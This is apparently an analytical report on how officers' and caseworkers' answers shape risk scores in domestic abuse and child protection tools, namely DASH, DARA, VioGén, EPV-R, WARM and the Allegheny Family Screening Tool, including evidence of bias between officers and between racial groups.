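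Several of the officers' habits involve questions whose answers depend heavily on the officer. The questions about sex and pets, which one officer apparently left out after a "normal argument", have ICCs of 0.29 and 0.24. Since some officers tick "no" for questions they haven't asked, an officer who always asks about sexual abuse will record far more of it than one who seldom does.

Some questions on the form combine two ideas, which encourages officers to reword them. One covers both control and jealousy, and another covers both isolation and whether the abuser causes it. An officer who wants to sound natural will probably ask about only one of the two ideas.

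One officer recorded "no" for strangulation even though the victim had disclosed it. He had heard and remembered her account, since he later told colleagues that the man had been "grabbing her by the throat", but he apparently did not think that it counted. Officers may have forgotten other answers, because they commonly took notes by hand and filled in the computer form later in the shift. Observers found that the final version often differed from what they themselves remembered the victim saying.

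One officer tried to make a case look low-risk. Others deliberately gave a medium grade to a family they thought was at low risk, because they wanted it to receive bereavement support and the police did little with standard-risk cases.

Officers' belief that they could tell "genuine" victims from people having an argument helps explain many of these habits. An officer who has decided that a call is just an argument will be embarrassed to ask the question about sex, see no harm in a leading question and think a "yes" is exaggerated. The completed form then has few ticks, which seems to confirm the officer's first impression.

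Sometimes the belief prevents an assessment altogether. A neighbour reported a man behaving threateningly outside his former partner's house while she was out. The officer told the observer that he did not generally consider a form necessary unless there had been a crime, although his force required one in every case. Nobody contacted the woman to assess her risk. A few weeks later the same man attacked her, and she was seriously injured when she jumped from a first-floor window to escape. An assessment might not have prevented this. The case also shows a limit of the statistical study, which could count only completed forms.

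### Whether the victim's ethnicity changes the answers

An officer's idea of a "genuine" victim could easily include a stereotype about race, class or sex. The statistical study did not test this, because its model included no information about the victim. Myhill and colleagues did not examine the officer's sex either. They therefore showed that officers differ, but not that officers treat groups differently.

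*Identifying predictors of harm within Black, Asian, and other racially minoritised communities* (Adisa, Bland and Weir, 2021) analysed domestic abuse crimes in three police forces, of which only Bedfordshire supplied DASH grades. Officers there graded 13.8% of cases with a white British suspect as high risk. The share was higher for every other ethnic group, and highest for white suspects who were not British, at almost one and a half times the white British rate.

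These figures are very limited evidence about input bias, because they cover the suspect's ethnicity rather than the victim's, and the officer's grade rather than the answers. The suspect's ethnicity was missing from almost a third of the records, and the figures were not adjusted for how serious the cases were. Adisa and colleagues say the statistics offer "little more than context". If officers thought minority men more dangerous but believed minority women less readily, the two prejudices could also cancel out, and the grades for couples from the same minority might look much like everyone else's.

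Ngozi Fulani, who runs Sistah Space, a charity for victims of African and Caribbean heritage, told Reuters that the DASH questionnaire may not work for many of them because they mistrust the police. Sarah Pemberton, a criminologist quoted in Birmingham City University's *Expert warns DASH questionnaire only offers 'snapshot' of risks for domestic abuse* (2025), argues that the form does not reflect the lives of victims from the global majority (people who are not white). If a woman says "no" because she fears what the police will do, her form will understate her risk even if the officer asks every question properly and records every answer accurately.

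Survey research shows that an interviewer's race can strongly affect people's answers. Myhill and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which people were five times as likely to agree that most white people can be trusted when the interviewer was white as when the interviewer was Black. But that question was about race, so the effect on a question about strangulation could be much smaller.

A force could test for differences between groups by extending the model:

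logit(Pr(yᵢⱼ = 1)) = β₀ + β₁Gᵢⱼ + uⱼ + vⱼGᵢⱼ

Gᵢⱼ is 1 if the victim belongs to a particular group, β₁ is the average gap between that group and other victims, and vⱼ is how much officer j's gap differs from that average. The average gap alone might reflect real differences in abuse or in willingness to talk. But if the gap varied greatly between officers who worked the same district and shifts, the officers would be a likely cause. The test would still not detect any prejudice that all the officers shared equally.

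### Whether the grades identify the victims in danger

Officers' risk grades in Greater Manchester hardly predicted further violence, which suggests that officers' errors mattered. Figures given by Black and colleagues imply that the high-risk grades missed 89% of the incidents that were followed by a further report of serious violence or a sexual offence. Assigning the same number of high-risk grades at random would have missed 91%. Grogger (2024), in *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, gives an AUC of 0.515 for the grades, barely better than chance, and reports that statistical models built on police records did better.

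A high-risk grade may bring help that prevents violence, so some grades that look wrong could be successes. Grogger and two colleagues tried to correct for this and still found that officers had little skill at predicting violence. Officers gave too much weight to vivid facts. A threat to kill raised the chance of a high-risk grade by 11.5 percentage points more than it raised the chance of further violence, and for an injury the difference was 8.4 points. Officers gave no extra weight to the abuser's problems with drink or drugs, which did predict violence. In the other force, the answer to the injury question depended least on the officer, so a consistently recorded answer can still lead to a bad grade.

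Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier found in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* that using information not on the form improved the predictions of more skilled officers but worsened those of less skilled officers.

A Welsh force had better results. Caulfield, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *The Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence (DASH) Risk Assessment*, studied Dyfed-Powys Police, which had trained its frontline staff, set up a desk to give officers background information during a call, and required supervisors to review each grade. Of 62 cases that were followed by deadly or potentially deadly violence, officers had graded 16 (26%) as high risk, compared with 23 of 432 (5%) in a control group. The AUC was 0.67.

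This is encouraging but does not prove the training worked, because the study has no comparison from before the changes. Its control group also contained only people with a single recorded incident, who should be easier to tell apart from the most violent offenders than people in a normal mix of cases. Officers had still given a lower grade in almost three quarters of the cases that came before the deadly violence.

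### DARA, the replacement form

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, responded to research on DASH by designing the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment, or DARA. Its questions are simpler, and for many kinds of abuse officers ask how often something happens instead of whether it happens. This ought to help with some of the problems observers saw, because officers have less reason to reword a simple question, and "how often" is harder to ask in a way that invites a no. A victim whose former partner stalks her occasionally can also say so without having to decide whether his behaviour is "constant".

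The College of Policing tested DARA in three police forces. Its announcement, *Police better equipped to spot controlling behaviour*, reports a 38% increase in the proportion of officers who reached the same decision about risk as a domestic abuse expert, but gives no starting figure. If half the officers had agreed with the expert before, a 38% increase would bring the share to 69%.

This result measures officers' agreement with an expert, although people sometimes take it to measure agreement between officers. Officers who all made the same mistake would agree perfectly with one another but never with the expert. To find out whether DARA has reduced the officer effect, a force would have to fit the earlier model to DARA forms or have two officers assess the same victims.

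Officers in the pilot also recorded controlling behaviour more often, but Myhill and colleagues note that this did not always lead to a suitable risk grade. An officer who thinks that only physical violence is dangerous can record months of control accurately and still choose "standard". Amber Leeson, a former officer who has used the forms, says in Police Professional's *Former police officer to research domestic abuse risk assessment tools* (2025) that with both forms, an armed stranger starts asking intimate questions without building rapport and may take a frightened victim's "no" as the truth.

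DARA has not fully replaced DASH. In August 2025 the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) called DARA the recommended form for frontline officers and said many forces used it, some with DASH as a second, more detailed assessment. The following month, Leeson said most forces still used DASH. SafeLives' *Risk pathways and our position on DASH* (2025) points out that other agencies could not simply adopt DARA, because it is only for the police and does not cover every form of abuse, such as honour-based abuse.

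### The 2025 review and the dispute over who is at fault

DASH became a political issue in the summer of 2025. The Week's *Dash* reports that Jess Phillips, then the minister for safeguarding, told the BBC that it "doesn't work". In fuller remarks reported in Today's Family Lawyer's *Dash assessment failures*, she described this view as her instinct, warned that a better tool would not improve outcomes on its own, and said that the professionals involved mattered most.

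Ellen Miller, the head of SafeLives, defended the DASH form more strongly. "The problem is police officers' values and behaviours," she said in Reuters' *Exclusive-Britain reassesses 'flawed' domestic abuse risk tool* (2025). But she also wanted the form rewritten.

The officer-effect study supports only half of her argument. Officers recorded very different answers on an identical form, and even a perfect form could not wholly prevent that. But the same officers' answers varied much more on some questions than on others, and their values and training alone cannot explain that without considering the questions' content and wording. The DARA pilot also suggests that a new form can change officers' decisions, even if it cannot change their beliefs. SafeLives has an interest in the answer because it helped develop DASH, as the College does because of its interest in DARA.

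The murder of Bethany Fields shows how the two faults can combine. A month before her former boyfriend killed her, she told police in northern England about his abuse, including a threat to kill her, but they did not assess her as high risk. Reuters reports that the police watchdog found the officer was too inexperienced for the task and not properly supervised. The watchdog also criticised the form's third option, "don't know", because it made officers less likely to establish whether the answer was really "yes".

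At first it was unclear what the government had commissioned. Miller told Reuters that SafeLives was looking at how a review and a bigger rewrite might happen. Two weeks later the charity described its work as a short exercise to gather views, and said it was "not a review or rewrite of DASH". The New Statesman (2025) criticised the choice of a charity that had built the form, but also reported that the Home Office insisted the project was not a formal review of DASH. Refuge (2025), another domestic abuse charity, supported a government-led review.

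In a written answer of 24 November 2025, published in Parallel Parliament's *Gender Based Violence* (2025), Phillips set out two pieces of work. The new National Centre for Violence Against Women and Girls and Public Protection would carry out a "robust review" of the risk tools available to the police. SafeLives would consult charities and experts, and its findings would inform guidance on how agencies should work together. The guidance would be non-statutory, so agencies would have no legal duty to follow it.

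Phillips had left the post by July 2026, and a Commons exchange published by Westminster Brief refers to her as the former minister. The government has continued with other measures, including new protection notices and orders that the Home Office's *Strongest ever protections for domestic abuse victims rolled out* (2026) announced for all of England and Wales in late November. As of early December 2026, the National Centre does not appear to have published the results of its review. The questions officers ask victims still seem to vary between police forces.

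## Police risk scores for violence against women in Spain

In most of Spain, police officers fill in a form and a program called VioGén uses it to calculate the risk grade. Catalonia and the Basque Country have their own tools. In England and Wales, officers fill in a similar form but grade the risk themselves. Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to estimate how likely a man is to attack the same woman again. By January 2025, police had used it to make more than 7.1 million assessments, covering over 831,500 women, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025).

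### From a statement to a risk level

An officer interviews the woman and, where possible, the man and people who know them. In the version that Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes, the officer then marks each of 35 risk indicators as present or not present. San Martín Segura (2023), in *Prevención algorítmica de la violencia de género*, notes that officers can also enter "not known". The program adds up the answers:

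score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₅x₃₅

Each x is 1 if the officer marked that indicator as present and 0 if not, and each w is the indicator's weight. The ministry has not published the full algorithm, but Eticas found the cut-offs for an earlier version in a doctoral thesis by one of its developers. The table's last column gives the longest time police could wait under the 2019 rules before reassessing the woman.

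| Score | Risk level | Reassessment within |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9.4 | Not appreciated | 90 days |
| 9.4 to 21.9 | Low | 60 days |
| 21.9 to 34.7 | Medium | 30 days |
| 34.7 to 45.3 | High | 7 days |
| Above 45.3 | Extreme | 72 hours |

In that version, a mental disorder in the man added three points. If the rest of a woman's form came to 33 points, an officer who missed the disorder would rate her at medium risk instead of high.

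BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a case in which the risk level affected how soon police would follow up. Lina told police in January 2025 that her former partner had threatened her. VioGén put her at medium risk, and a court refused her a restraining order. Three weeks later, before her reassessment was due, she died in a fire at her home, and police arrested the former partner. If she had been rated high risk, she would have had a follow-up within a week. Her case does not show whether an officer recorded any answer wrongly.

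### Why the first answers matter so much

An officer who thinks the calculated level is too low can raise it, but nobody can lower it. Officers rarely raise it. Eticas cites a 2014 study in which they left the level unchanged in 95% of cases. The figure is old, but the BBC was still quoting it in 2025.

If wrong answers give 10 women in 100 a risk level that is too low, and officers raise the level in five cases out of 100, they can correct at most half of these errors. If they choose the five at random, they will correct about one error in 20. So for nearly every woman, the level depends on what the officer recorded at the start.

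Eticas interprets the 95% agreement rate as a sign that officers delegate their judgement to the algorithm. That may be true, but a simpler explanation is that the answers already reflect the officers' judgement. The officer who could raise the risk level has usually just filled in the form. An officer who did not believe a woman's account of a threat will have marked the threat as absent, and will find the resulting low score reasonable.

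The ban on lowering the risk level protects women from officers who think the program overestimates risk. But it also leaves officers who want a lower level with only one way to get it, which is to change the answers, as some American probation officers do when they don't like a score. Eticas did not examine whether officers in Spain do this.

A judge can ask forensic specialists for a second assessment, which could catch some errors. But Bolaños reports in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (2026) that the specialist units are overloaded or do not exist yet.

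### What Eticas heard from women

Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, offered the ministry a free and confidential audit in 2018. The ministry did not take up the offer, so Eticas audited VioGén from outside, without the system's data. It held telephone interviews with 31 women who had been through the system between 2019 and 2021, surveyed seven lawyers and spoke to two representatives of the Ana Bella Foundation, a charity for survivors. It also analysed court records of 126 women who had gone to the police before their partners or former partners killed them.

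Over 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Many answered it just after an attack, when they could hardly organise their thoughts. One had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Others found the questions ambiguous. Few knew they could have a lawyer with them, and one thought the risk score set the distance in metres for a restraining order.

The interviews are better evidence of how errors can arise than of how often they do. Eticas acknowledges that the sample was small and unrepresentative. All 31 women came through the Ana Bella Foundation's network, and women who seek out such a network may have had worse experiences than others. The 80% figure also combines very different complaints. A woman who never learned what VioGén was may still have given accurate answers, so Eticas goes too far when it says that these problems led to "poor or biased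 inputs" in 80% of cases.

Three of the women had taken the same case to different officers. One, a migrant, said that the first officers refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. She travelled to another city, where police treated her well and VioGén rated her as high risk. If her account is right, the first officers showed open prejudice and turned her away before anyone had filled in a form, so an audit of completed forms would not detect it.

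Another woman said that an officer called her a liar. She waited 12 hours at the station until the next shift, when a different officer took her complaint. Her experience fits the large differences between officers that researchers measured in England, but it does not show that belonging to any group affected how she was treated.

### The proper victim

Officers may share an idea of how a real victim behaves. Farías Pereira (2024), in *The relevance of the data collection process in the VioGén system*, argues that criminal law has helped to create this idea. The law requires a precise offence and an individual victim, so it tends to treat physical injury as the standard case and a passive, cooperative woman as the standard victim. Women who behave differently are stereotyped, for example as the vindictive wife, the woman who reports for money or the irrational woman who withdraws her complaint.

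These expectations can conflict. A proper victim is expected to be visibly shaken, but also to give the police a clear and complete account. The shock that leaves a woman visibly shaken may also keep her from giving such an account.

According to Farías Pereira, a woman's incomplete account could distort the score in two ways. The system may treat missing information as a sign of low risk, which follows from the formula if an unrecorded threat adds nothing to the total. Or the officer may fill the gap from his own impression, which can be shaped by stereotypes. An officer who thinks violence is normal in some cultures might be less alarmed when a woman from one of them reports it. Women in equal danger would then get different protection depending on how they tell their stories and who listens.

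The claim is plausible, and British observers saw something similar when officers sorted "genuine" victims from people having an argument. But Farías Pereira relies on legal theory and Eticas' interviews, and did not compare statements with completed forms. Researchers could test the claim directly by giving officers recordings of the same statement by a calm woman and a tearful one, or by women with different accents, and comparing the boxes the officers tick.

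### What the deaths show about groups

Of the 126 women in the court records, 71 had no protection order when they died. Eticas found little difference by nationality, as 43% of Spanish women (34 of 80) and 46% of foreign women (21 of 46) had an order. The difference was larger between women with children, of whom 48% had an order (48 of 100), and women without children, of whom 29% did (6 of 21).

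These data are too limited to support Eticas's conclusion that childless women "were systematically assigned lower risk scores". They record protection orders, which judges grant, and contain no VioGén scores. They also include only 21 childless women, and with so few, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

Martinez, Garcia and colleagues at the University of Málaga ask whether foreign-born women really suffer less repeat violence after a first report, or just go back to the police less often. They found five times as many killings after a police report among foreign-born women as among women born in Spain, presumably adjusted for the size of each group. Killings are rare and may have different causes from other violence, but counting them does not depend on the victim's willingness to report again.

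If foreign-born women do return to the police less often, even perfect interviewing would not make the scores fair. The developers tested the earlier version's weights by following 3,907 women for several months to see who suffered further violence. If some groups reported less of the violence they suffered, their answers would look less dangerous in the outcome data than they were.

### The Basque item about culture

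The Basque police, the Ertzaintza, have used a different tool since 2007. The current version, EPV-R, dates from 2010 and has 20 items worth up to 48 points. In AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*, chief inspector Oskar Fernandez explains that a score above 10 means medium risk, above 18 high and above 24 severe.

Officers must judge whether the man is very jealous and can give up to three points for it. Fernandez says that jealousy is sometimes so obvious that "it is not necessary to be a psychologist" to see it. That is surely true of some men, but others are harder to judge. In the English force discussed earlier, some officers ticked a similar item several times as often as their colleagues.

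The first item on the list adds one point if the man or the woman is a "foreigner". Fernandez says this means someone whose culture is not Western, so a French person would not count. The police have no list of countries, so one officer might count a Bolivian as foreign but not an Argentine, while another might count both or neither. Officers could also disagree about a Spaniard with Moroccan parents.

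This item combines design bias and input bias. The designers decided that origin should raise the score, and each officer decides whose origin counts. A list of countries would remove most of the officer's discretion but keep the designers' choice to count origin, whereas deleting the item would remove both.

The designers had some evidence for including it. They built the original tool from data on 1,081 men reported to the Basque police in 2005 and 2006, of whom 269 had committed severe violence. Immigrants made up 35.7% of the severe group and 25.9% of the rest, so about 31% of immigrants were in the severe group, compared with 22% of other men.

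But police officers had sorted the men into the two groups. If they judged immigrants' violence more harshly, this would have produced the pattern that seemed to justify the item. The developers could not use this sample to tell such bias from a real difference. Their comparison also wasn't about "non-Western culture". The immigrants over-represented in the severe group were mainly Latin American and African, and many people would call Latin American culture Western.

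An extra point changes the risk level only when the score is just below a cut-off. It would move a foreign couple with 18 points from medium to high, while a Spanish woman in equal danger would stay at medium. The foreign woman might then get more protection and the man more restrictions, so the same stereotype can help her and harm him.

### A score made of judgements

AlgorithmWatch reports on a preliminary 2022 study, co-authored by Oxford Internet Institute researcher Ana Valdivia, in which the Basque tool rated 53% of severe cases as low risk. In the final analysis, published in 2024, the figure was 52%, or 140 of the 269 severe cases in the developers' sample.

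This is a serious weakness, although some of the 140 men below the high-risk cut-off may have counted as medium risk. The figure also comes from the original scoring, which gave every item one point, so EPV-R may have a different error rate. It measures how well the tool recognised severe violence that had already happened, which should be easier than predicting the next attack.

The developers chose a cut-off of 10 points to avoid labelling too many men as dangerous. At that level, the tool caught 48% of the severe cases and wrongly flagged 19% of the less severe ones. A cut-off of 8 would have caught about 65% of the severe cases but wrongly flagged about 35% of the less severe ones. Valdivia argues that missing a severe case is the worse mistake, because a false alarm mostly leads to extra resources and protection. That is right for the woman, but a wrongly flagged man may also lose some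 of his freedom of movement.

Judges receive the EPV-R result with the police report in every case. Valdivia and her co-authors object that the result looks like objective data to judges, when it is a sum of human judgements about things like jealousy and intent. A lawyer can ask a witness why she thinks a man is jealous, but cannot get that explanation from a total score of 17. Officers need to complete only 12 of the 20 items, and the tool fills in missing answers with an average, so a judge cannot tell how much of a score comes from actual answers.

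Julián García, an examining judge in the Basque Country for 14 years who contributed to the study, remembers a man who watched his partner's home from a bench and rang her bell at night. The woman and her daughter needed mental health treatment. EPV-R rated the risk as low, but García was able to grant a protection order because he had other evidence. He says judges must sometimes decide within an hour.

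VioGén's results also go into the court file, although San Martín Segura notes that its designers made it for police decisions. The ministry's *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020) warns that an assessment never proves the reported facts. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga, told the BBC that VioGén is only one element in her decisions and that she sometimes grants orders to women it rates as low risk.

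### How the authorities defend the tools

Juan José López-Ossorio, the ministry's head of research on gender violence, dismisses the Eticas audit. He told the BBC that nobody can interpret VioGén properly without seeing its data, which Eticas had not done. This is a fair objection to the claim about childless women but a weak reply to the interviews, which did not depend on that data. The ministry itself had declined to provide access. López-Ossorio fears that an outside audit could endanger women whose cases are on file.

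He also says that police protection substantially reduces further violence. If so, that is a strong reason to have a protection system, but it does not show that the right women get the most protection. A homicide risk scale that the ministry added in 2019 is more relevant. Its developers report that it flags 84% of homicide cases and 40% of other cases. San Martín Segura explains that the main form is also set to avoid missing dangerous cases, even if that exaggerates some risks. A cautious cut-off can make up for some missing answers, but officers may still record answers less completely for some groups than for others.

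Officers can raise the risk level EPV-R assigns but not lower it. Fernandez says they normally do raise it, although the force keeps no count. He defends the tool on its results, saying that no woman under the Ertzaintza's protection has been murdered since 2011. AlgorithmWatch points out that 20 women died in gender-violence murders in the Basque Country between 2011 and 2020, and that the official figures do not show which of them had protection. A woman the tool wrongly rated as low risk might have had little or no protection, so the tool could make serious errors even if no protected woman was murdered.

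### New rules and new indicators

The ministry introduced a new platform, VioGén-2, in October 2024, and a new police protocol took effect in mid-2025. The trade union CCOO reports that the protocol abolishes the "not appreciated" level, which covered 45% of active cases in 2021. This removes a label that many women took to mean that the police did not believe them, but does not change how officers decide which indicators are present.

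In October 2026 the Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review of the VioGén algorithms because only 1% of active cases were at high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). The share was also low in earlier years, at 0.85% nationally in 2021 and 0.2% in 2015. It is a poor measure of how VioGén rates women when they first report, because police lower the level as danger passes. In the city of Málaga alone, the program rates nine or ten women a month at extreme risk, yet only about 14 active cases nationwide were at that level in the 2021 figures.

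The acting interior minister announced a new assessment on 1 December 2026 that includes indicators such as digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, adds that the ministry drew on dozens of murders and attempted murders, and that the next government will have to put the protocol into effect.

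The new indicators respond to a complaint that Eticas heard from women and lawyers, who thought VioGén undervalued abuse without physical violence. But the indicators may also give officers more to interpret. An officer can easily count a hundred messages in a day, but has to judge whether a man who keeps the bank card is controlling his wife or just managing the household money. That judgement could depend on what the officer thinks is normal for a couple like them.

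## Caseworkers' ratings in American child protection

American child protection agencies began using scoring tools in the 1980s to make caseworkers more consistent and less biased. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 30 states have adopted one of these tools, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM). The caseworker who investigates a report of abuse or neglect rates the family on a list of risk factors and gives an overall rating from 0 (no risk) to 5 (high risk). In Washington, if the overall rating was 0 to 2, the agency referred the family to local services and closed the case quickly. If it was 3 or more, the agency investigated further.

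Some of the factors, such as the child's age, require no judgement. But the caseworker must also rate how nurturing a parent is, how much stress the parent is under, and how well the parent cooperates with the agency. A higher number means more risk, so a less cooperative parent gets a higher rating.

Caseworkers also describe each family in written notes, so researchers can compare a worker's ratings with the same worker's account. Saxena and colleagues did this for 2,000 Washington cases, using data from an earlier project whose researchers had read the notes and coded the risks in them as numbers. Caseworkers chose "no risk" on the form in 31.5% of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, and in 27% of cases where the notes described economic hardship. In the largest mismatch, they rated the risk from a child's inability to protect itself as moderate or higher in 45% of cases where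 the notes indicated no such risk.

These mismatches do not show which record was right, and some have innocent explanations. A caseworker might rate a child's risk as high because of past sexual abuse, then write in the notes that the danger has passed because the mother is now protecting the child. Risk can also change between the form and the notes, and the researchers who coded the notes had to use their own judgement. But the notes usually contain the reason for a rating, which anyone who later sees only the number will miss.

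### How distrust becomes risk

Saxena and colleagues also built a statistical model to find which ratings best predicted the overall rating. Cooperation with the agency was among the strongest predictors, with an odds ratio of 1.52. If that is the effect of one step on the scale, a family with a 20% chance of a high overall rating would have a 28% chance after one step towards "uncooperative" and 47% after three. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 1.8, so cooperation was not clearly a stronger predictor than nurturance (1.48) or the parent's stress (1.41).

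The same caseworker gave both ratings, so the model predicts one of the worker's opinions from another. The result therefore does not show that uncooperative parents are more likely to hurt their children. Cooperation ratings also had correlations of 0.5 or more with ratings of parenting skills, nurturance and protection of the child. Parents who refuse help may really be worse at all of these, but a caseworker who has been turned away may also think less of everything else about the parent.

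Suppose a mother lost contact with her parents when an agency put her in foster care as a child. When a caseworker arrives, she gives one-word answers and refuses a parenting class. The caseworker may conclude that she is hiding something, or that she does not care enough to accept help. Another caseworker might ask about her past, explain what the visit is for, and have a much fuller conversation with her. Saxena and colleagues point out that families engage more when caseworkers listen, are reliable and show respect, yet the form records cooperation as a quality of the parent, who has no say in the rating.

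A parent's cooperation could still matter to a child's safety. A parent who won't let anybody see an injured child is a serious worry, and engaging families in services can affect whether abuse recurs. But the rating measures how a parent responds to the agency's help, not whether the help works. The item comes from a set of scales published in 1987. Saxena and colleagues report that later tools reused several of the scales' items, though nobody knows how well those items predict repeated abuse.

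Later models may include the rating because a number on a form is easy to use as an input. If an agency trains a model on old forms and the outcomes of those cases, the model may link high scores for non-cooperation with the removal of children. Some of those parents may have lost their children partly because the caseworker found them uncooperative. The model would then predict removals well, and a test against past removals would not reveal the problem. Developers have tended to leave out caseworkers' notes, which might have explained the rating, although Rotterdam's welfare office used such notes in a fraud model.

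Saxena and colleagues did not test whether caseworkers rated Black and white parents' cooperation differently, but there is reason to suspect that they might have. More than half of Black children in the United States go through a child protection investigation, about twice the proportion of white children, so Black parents are more likely to have dealt with the agency before and to be wary of it. As with the LSI-R's items on attitudes to authority, any racial gap in the ratings could come from the tool's design, from caseworkers' prejudice, or from both.

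### The Texas studies

In *The Intersection of Race, Poverty, and Risk in Child Welfare Decision-Making*, Rivaux and Dettlaff (2009) analysed Texas cases from September 2003 to February 2005, using data on race, family income and caseworkers' risk ratings. Among 123,621 cases that had reached the stage of deciding on services, Black families had 1.77 times white families' odds of losing a child to substitute care rather than getting help at home, after adjusting for income, assessed risk and other factors. If the agency removed children from 10% of white families, it would remove them from about 16% of otherwise similar Black families.

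An earlier analysis, *The intersection of race, poverty and risk* (2008), found that among low-income children whom the agency removed, Black children had lower average risk scores than white children, according to Texans Care for Children's *Racial Justice Requires Improvements to the Texas CPS System* (2020). The researchers concluded that officials tolerated more risk in white families before intervening.

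The comparison of averages is weak evidence for this, because averages can differ even when the threshold is the same. Suppose an agency removes every child who scores 6 or more, whatever the child's race. If 80% of the Black children it removes score 6 and 20% score 9, their average is 6.6. If the white children it removes are split evenly between 6 and 9, their average is 7.5. The odds ratio of 1.77 is better evidence because it compares families with similar ratings.

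But even that comparison depends on what the ratings mean. In each row of the table below, Black and white families are in equal danger.

| What caseworkers do | Do Black families lose children more often? | Is there a racial gap among families with equal ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| Overrate Black families' risk and follow the ratings | Yes | No |
| Rate everyone fairly, but remove Black children at lower ratings | Yes | Yes |
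| Underrate Black families' risk, but follow the actual danger | No | Yes |

The Texas researchers favour the explanation in the second row, which is probably the most natural. The third seems less likely, but a study that takes the ratings as given can't rule it out. The first row is the most important for input bias. If prejudice enters through the rating, adjusting for the rating removes the evidence of it. The true effect of race could be larger than 1.77 if caseworkers also rated Black families too high.

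Including caseworkers' risk ratings in an analysis can substantially change its results. *Disentangling substantiation* (Dettlaff, Rivaux and colleagues, 2011) examined an earlier decision in 186,182 cases, which was whether caseworkers substantiated a report by finding that abuse or neglect had occurred. Without the risk ratings, race made no significant difference, and the poorest families had almost twice the odds of a substantiated report that the richest had. With the ratings included, Black families had about 15% higher odds than white families, and the poorest families had slightly lower odds than the richest.

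So Black families' reports were substantiated about as often as white families' reports, but at lower risk ratings. One explanation is again a lower threshold for Black families. Another is that substantiation concerns a past incident, whereas a risk rating concerns future harm, so a family can have a proven incident and still be at low risk. The state agency's own report, Texas DFPS (2006), found no significant statewide link between race and removal after adjusting for other factors. These studies make unequal treatment in Texas plausible, but their results depend heavily on which factors the researchers adjust for.

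Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) studied over 200,000 allegations in Michigan without using the caseworkers' ratings. Call screeners and the investigators who visit families get their cases there almost at random. Black children were 55% more likely to enter foster care than white children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. Call screeners accounted for at most 19% of this gap, and investigators for the rest.

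This is much stronger evidence that officials treat similar families differently. The study measured future maltreatment mainly by whether there was a later investigation. That may be more likely for a Black child, but this would probably make the 55% too low. Because the study measured final decisions, it cannot show whether investigators asked different questions, gave different ratings, or reached different conclusions from the same ratings. It suggests that the people who fill in forms like WARM deserve more attention than the people who answer the phone.

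### Allegheny County's screening tool

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in the Pennsylvania county that includes Pittsburgh, needs no ratings from the person handling the case. Since August 2016, staff who screen calls about possible neglect have used it to help decide which families to investigate. State law requires an investigation of more serious allegations, such as physical or sexual abuse, so the tool does not affect whether those are investigated.

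After reading the report and the family's history, the screener runs the tool, which calculates a score from 1 to 20 using linked records about everyone in the case, including past child protection reports, jail and court records, and use of public services. Race is not an input. The original version predicted whether the agency would remove the child and whether somebody would report the child again, and it showed the highest score for any child in the case. A removal score of 18 or more made investigation the default, so a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

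*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) argues that tools of this kind, which use existing records, are less open to subjective claims and mistakes than the more common ones that rely on workers' answers. That is right about the current call, since the screener has no attitude item to adjust. But the records contain the results of earlier judgements by teachers, police officers and caseworkers. The outcome, a child's removal, is also a judgement, made by an investigator and then a court. If Allegheny's investigators behaved like Michigan's, a model trained on removals would learn some of their bias.

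### Eubanks on discretion and reporting

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, watched a screener at work in the county's call centre in November 2016. One of her objections in *A Child Abuse Prediction Model Fails Poor Families* (2018) is that the tool draws only on records of public services, which are fuller for poor families. Erin Dalton, the county's director of data analysis, admits in the article that "We definitely oversample the poor," but thinks the data can help protect children.

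Eubanks also argues that most of the racial disparity arises before a screener makes any decision, because people report Black families more often. In her view, a tool that limits screeners' discretion therefore targets the wrong step. It also moves discretion to the people who report families and the people who design the model, rather than eliminating it. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* similarly examines the tool's technical design choices as policy decisions.

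The county's figures support the first part of this argument. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that 13.5% of residents are Black, but about 50% of the neglect reports that screeners handle, and 55% of those they choose to investigate, involve a Black child. The figure for residents includes adults, so the comparison is imperfect, but the share rises far more at reporting than at screening. In Texas in 2019, Black children were 11% of all children, 18% of those reported, and 20% of those investigated.

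These figures do not show how much of the difference in reporting is due to prejudice. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse in Black children and to overlook it in white children. They also cite evidence that poverty causes some maltreatment and that differences in actual risk are probably the main reason for the disparities. In that case, a racial gap would exist even if everyone reported families fairly.

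A neighbour's call brings a family to the screener's attention, and the record of that call can raise the family's score the next time somebody rings. A screener who knows that the earlier calls came from a feuding relative can discount them. If the county stopped screeners from doing this, the relative's calls would count for more. Eubanks is right that this would move discretion rather than end it, but whether the result was fairer would depend on how well screeners had been using their discretion.

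### What screeners did with the scores

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had always followed the score. The figures cover children in cases where screeners had a choice.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
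|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

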